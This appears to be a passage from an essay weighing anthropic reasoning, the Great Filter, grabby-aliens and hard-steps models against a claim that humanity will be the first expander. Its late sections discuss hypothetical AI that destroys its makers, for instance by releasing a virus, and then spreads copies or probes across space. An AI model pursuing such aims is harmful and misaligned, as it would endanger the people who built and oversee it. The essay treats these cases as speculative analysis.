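Under SIA, a universe that is 95% full gets more weight than one that is 10% full. It has less empty space, but civilizations arise in that space thirty times as often. Where the weight peaks, other expanders already hold most galaxies, so humanity could be first only in its own region.

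To turn these weights into probabilities, one must multiply them by a prior. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) had done this with a very similar model. Its prior gives equal weight to each order of magnitude of the rate at which expanders appear. Combined with SIA, this prior makes every filled fraction between zero and one equally likely. The chance that we can see at least one expander is then 1 − v³/c³ for fronts moving at speed v, which is 88% at 0.5c, 27% at 0.9c and 3% at 0.99c. So under SIA, too, an empty sky is easy to explain only if fronts are fast.

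Kipping calls his SIA weighting heuristic, and it takes the present date as fixed. Newer versions of SIA count moments of experience across all of history, so using them would require extending the model into the far future, when stars stop forming and the model no longer applies. He roughly estimates that universes with a high spawn rate would still be favored, which would mean that others exist and that the universe is about to fill up, but he warns that this estimate does not replace the full calculation.

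Kipping also sees some tacit support for expanders in SIA. If nothing ever filled galaxies, SIA would favour a universe crowded with civilizations, which seems to conflict with the silence. Something must therefore be limiting the number of observers, though he acknowledges that expanders are not the only candidate.

Olson considers SIA itself the weakest part of the argument. However broad the prior, SIA narrows the rate to a range of about three orders of magnitude, using little more than the fact that we exist now in a galaxy nobody has taken. The worry is that this is too strong a conclusion to draw from so little evidence. Philosophers illustrate the same problem with the "presumptuous philosopher", who is so sure that observers are plentiful that he keeps betting on it even as experimental evidence against it accumulates.

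The estimated chance that humanity has rivals depends heavily on the choice of rule. Center on Long-Term Risk started from a prior similar to that of Sandberg and colleagues and asked whether other expanders will appear in our future light cone, the region that our descendants could still affect. SIA makes it almost certain that there will be many. SSA gives about 85% confidence that there will be none, if the reference class is civilizations that have reached at least our stage but have not expanded. That figure would reverse if we were certain that planets around very long-lived stars can support advanced life. Under some decision theories, a person who rejects SIA but wants to maximize total welfare should still act as if there will be many expanders.

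Berezin's claim is therefore most plausible under SSA, where its support comes from a prior that civilizations are rare. This is awkward for him, because he offered the anthropic principle as a way to avoid assumptions about rarity.

SIA also weakens his forecast that humanity will be the destroyer. That forecast depends on q, the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, treat q as unknown and find that SIA divides the prior probability of each value by q. SIA favors small values because when few civilizations expand, many more like ours can arise before the universe fills. Someone who began by thinking q equally likely to be one in ten or one in a thousand would end up 99% confident in one in a thousand.

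SIA favours slow fronts for the same reason, dividing the probability of each speed by v³. If speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c were equally likely at first, the slower one becomes favoured by 729 to 1. Failing to find any expanders would shift the estimate back towards higher speeds, and a survey certain to detect every visible one would cancel the effect of SIA on speed. It would not change the estimate of q, which Olson and Ord expect to recover only if humanity survives long enough to build the technology for expansion.

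## The Great Filter, grabby aliens and AI that expands

An older argument also depends on the chance that a civilization like ours goes on to expand. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that fills the visible universe. They are the right star system, something that reproduces (such as RNA), simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humanity has reached, and a "colonization explosion". As far as we can see, nothing around the billion trillion stars in our past has completed all nine. At least one step must be far harder than it looks, and Hanson calls the steps' combined difficulty the Great Filter.

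The worrying part appears when we split the path at the present:

chance of the whole path = chance of reaching our stage × chance of expanding from there

The silence implies that a star has at most roughly a 1 in 10^21 chance of producing a civilization that expands. If one star in a million produces a civilization like ours, each has at most about a 1 in 10^15 chance of expanding. If only one star in 10^20 does, the chance could be as high as one in ten. The easier the past steps were, the worse our prospects are, so Hanson would regard independently evolved life on Mars as bad news. A radio signal from another civilization would also be bad news, especially if it came from nearby.

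Hanson suspects most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. In one illustration, he spreads it over eleven steps: nine in biology, one for getting a suitable planet and one for not destroying ourselves. If each step cuts the odds by a factor of 100, the combined odds are 1 in 10^22, which is low enough to explain the silence.

### Whether Berezin needs a filter

Berezin counts Great Filters among the "controversial assumptions" he wants to avoid. That objection is fair for any particular mechanism, such as nuclear war. But the Great Filter is the total improbability of the path from lifeless matter to an expanding civilization, whatever causes it, and being first among a great many stars already implies a large filter.

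Suppose each of N stars had an independent chance p of producing an expander before now. The probability that none did is about e^(−Np). In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, this probability is at least 50% only if p is about 7 in a trillion or lower. The eradication premise does not raise this probability, because it concerns what happens after the first expander sets out.

Berezin's best reply would be that this calculation leaves out selection effects. Some civilization has to be first, however many others would have followed. If the first one destroys or forestalls the rest, it sees an empty galaxy whether the galaxy would have produced a thousand expanders or only one, so it can't tell from the silence alone how common the others would have been.

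I think this reply works against the silence but has trouble with the date.

If a thousand expanders would have appeared at random times over ten billion years, the first should have appeared after about ten million years. Humanity arrived billions of years after rocky planets began to form. Unless something delays every civilization, our late arrival suggests that few others reached our stage before us, which would mean the filter up to that stage is large.

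Berezin's forecast also requires most of the filter to be behind us, since humanity can destroy others only if it has a decent chance of expanding. Hanson calls the prospect of expansion "optimistic", though he admits that many people would prefer a more stable future. Berezin considers expansion worse than extinction, so by his standards a large filter ahead of us would be better news, because it would protect others from us.

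### Hard steps and human earliness

A series of very unlikely steps could delay every civilization. In 1983 Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime, although nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution to the life of a star. He proposed that evolution had to pass one or two "hard steps", each normally taking far longer than the time available. Most planets would never get through them, and the few that did would tend to finish late.

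Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take an average of 0.24 hours each, even though one is ten times harder than the other, and an average of 0.24 hours remains. Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through a planet's history, and how long one took does not show how hard it was.

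The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T rises as T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of completing them. Having six steps helps Berezin's reply about selection, since the first of a thousand would-be expanders would then typically appear about 30% of the way through the period instead of a thousandth of the way. But six hard steps would also be a Great Filter.

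The same power law makes humanity look early. Some small stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, most civilizations should arise in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculated that with six hard steps, humanity is among the earliest 11% of civilizations even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years. If planets can stay habitable for over a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest 1%.

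The grabby aliens model offers an explanation for why we appeared so early in the universe's history. A grabby civilization expands fast, visibly changes the volume it occupies, lasts, and prevents others like us from arising there. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, everyone like us has to appear before they do, so our early date is unremarkable.

Their model has three parameters. The first is the number of hard steps, which they estimate from Earth's history. If n steps divide a window of 5.4 billion years into n + 1 roughly equal parts, the 1.1 billion years that Earth has left for complex life imply about 4 steps, and the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear imply about 12. They use 6 as a middle value.

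The second is the rate at which grabby civilizations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by treating today as a typical date for such a civilization to begin, even if humanity never becomes one. They compare this to judging an unfamiliar planet's gravity by how high you think you could jump there. The third is the speed of expansion, which they put at over half the speed of light because we see no grabby civilizations in the sky.

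On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

| | "First in, last out" | Grabby aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Number of expanders | One, which takes everything it can reach | Many, about one per million galaxies |
| Is humanity first? | Yes | Only in its own region |
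| What ends expansion | Nothing specified | Meeting another expander |
| Latecomers | Destroyed, mostly unnoticed | Cannot arise in occupied volumes |

In 1998, Hanson described an expansion "easily overpowering any less developed life in the way", which is a version of Berezin's eradication premise. In the grabby model, though, expansion mostly prevents other civilizations from arising, rather than destroying ones that already exist. We should expect even one other civilization to have ever arisen in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. If humanity's chance of expanding is much better than 1 in 10,000, a civilization expanding as Berezin describes would probably find no others to destroy, at least within the Milky Way.

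### Challenges to the hard steps

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which people usually take as a sign that it was improbable.

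An event may also seem to have happened only once because earlier examples died out without a trace. Biologists long thought that a complex cell had turned a photosynthetic bacterium into a working part of itself only once, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would have noticed. The first success can also prevent a second. For example, once photosynthesis had filled the air with oxygen, new life could no longer start the way the first life did. This is Berezin's idea on the scale of one planet, and it shows how an event can be unique without being improbable.

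Mills and colleagues suggest that humans appeared when they did because the environment was unsuitable earlier. They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. If they are right, long-lived planets lose much of their advantage, and humanity's early appearance needs less explanation.

Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He grants that any one step might have been delayed until conditions were right. But he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence for the steps to be roughly evenly spaced, with a similar interval left before Earth becomes uninhabitable. He also points out that if everything up to our stage was easy, an extremely large filter must lie ahead. The second point is stronger for anyone who thinks the silence needs explaining, although a rare one-time event in the past, such as getting the right kind of planet, could also explain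 it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's reanalysis raises a different problem. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but they conclude that humanity is early by comparing it with civilizations on planets of every lifespan. If they used the first comparison throughout, all the civilizations would appear within about 50 billion years, because stars stop forming. Humanity would then no longer be especially early, which would leave much less for the deadline to explain.

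### AI as a filter and as an expander

Berezin's example of a bad actor is a rogue AI that fills the supercluster with copies of itself. In *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes that AI instead stops civilizations from expanding. On this view, artificial superintelligence arrives before a civilization has settled securely on more than one planet, and technical civilizations typically last less than 200 years. If a new one arose in the galaxy every ten years, only about twenty would exist at any time, and we could easily have missed their signals.

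This explains missing signals better than missing expanders. Garrett's summary in The Conversation, *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, describes a threshold that "prevents most life from evolving into space-faring civilisations", but stopping most of them is not enough to explain why we see no expanders. Hanson noted that even if only one world in a million at our stage avoided destroying itself, most of the filter would remain unexplained. Such a survival rate would account for a factor of 10^6 out of 10^21, leaving 10^15.

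Universe Today, reporting on Garrett's paper, warns that a superintelligence might no longer need the life that created it. But such an AI can also outlive its makers, and may expand. Hanson made a related point about ecological collapse in 1998. He thought collapse could stop a civilization only if it came before machine intelligence freed that civilization from its biology.

A forum post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, uses the lack of any sign of aliens to argue against the fear of indifferent machines that consume resources without limit. Unless humanity is unique, the post argues, something must usually stop growth well before that point, though it accepts that the cause may be self-annihilation.

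How much this argument proves depends on how many civilizations have built advanced AI. Suppose N of them did so where we could see the results. Let d be the fraction that AI destroyed, a the fraction of those cases in which the AI then expanded, and s the fraction of surviving civilizations that expanded. Then

expected number of expansions = N × [d × a + (1 − d) × s]

If N is 1,000 and we see no expansion, probably no more than about 0.3% of the civilizations led to an expansion. But d could be anything from 0 to 1, because AI might have destroyed all 1,000 civilizations and then broken down, or harmed none of them while they all stayed at home. If N is zero, the silence provides no evidence about any of the three fractions. Sandberg and colleagues' estimates make that a serious possibility. Expanders moving at nearly the speed of light would weaken the inference further, because we would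 rarely see them before they reached us.

The silence is therefore evidence against a universe with many visible expanding AIs, but it shows very little about how dangerous AI is to its makers, so it is a poor basis for policy. In a discussion paper on AI and the Fermi paradox, Naudé recommends accelerating AI development as a precaution. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery takes Garrett's argument as a reason to develop space technology quickly.

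Ellery also points out that a filter can't explain the Fermi paradox if it destroys a civilization after that civilization has built self-replicating probes, because the probes carry on without their makers. For AI to be the filter, it has to destroy its makers while it still depends on them. An AI might be able to release a deadly virus, for example, before it could run the mines, power stations and chip factories that keep it working. This could happen to some civilizations, but it is much harder to believe that it happens to nearly all of them.

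### Machines that spread quietly

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, places the filter in the same gap. "Autonomous AI-cosmoindustry" is the stage at which AI can maintain and extend industry beyond the home planet with little biological help. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from it. He argues that old, stable civilizations probably never reached this stage anywhere within range of the Solar System, because any that did would have needed few resources to send probes.

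His figures support the claim that expansion would take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometer of solar collectors near Earth's orbit could gather within hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. If each probe built two or three more, they would number between a million and a billion within a few million years.

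Ivliev discusses the astronomer Sergey Popov's suggestion that rational AI would reject galactic expansion as a prestige project. Ivliev replies that it would still want backups in case of disaster at home. He expects these to be small machines that use little energy, carry archives and genetic information, and copy themselves only under strict limits. Surveys that look for the waste heat of whole galaxies would miss them.

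Quiet expansion would also weaken the case for fast grabby civilizations. Hanson and colleagues accept that if occupied regions look only slightly different from unoccupied ones, we can no longer infer from the empty sky how fast they grow. Astronomers might then find the borders of these regions as long, faint arcs across the sky.

However, Ivliev's main argument also counts against his prediction that probes would be quiet. He says that civilizations have different values, so they would not all refuse to send probes. For the same reason, they would not all keep their probes quiet. A few would presumably build on a large scale, and the commons argument suggests that those few would end up with most of the resources. Quiet probes could explain why we have not noticed some expanding civilizations, but we would still need another explanation for why we see no large-scale building.

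Ivliev and Ellery recommend searching the Solar System for traces of past visits. Ellery thinks that asteroid mining would be hard to tell from natural processes and that the Moon is a better place to look. Probes might have built nuclear reactors there from local materials, which would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. They might also have buried a gift in exchange for what they took, such as a machine that can build other machines. Any such find would count against Berezin's eradication premise, since it would mean an expander had reached the Solar System and left Earth intact.
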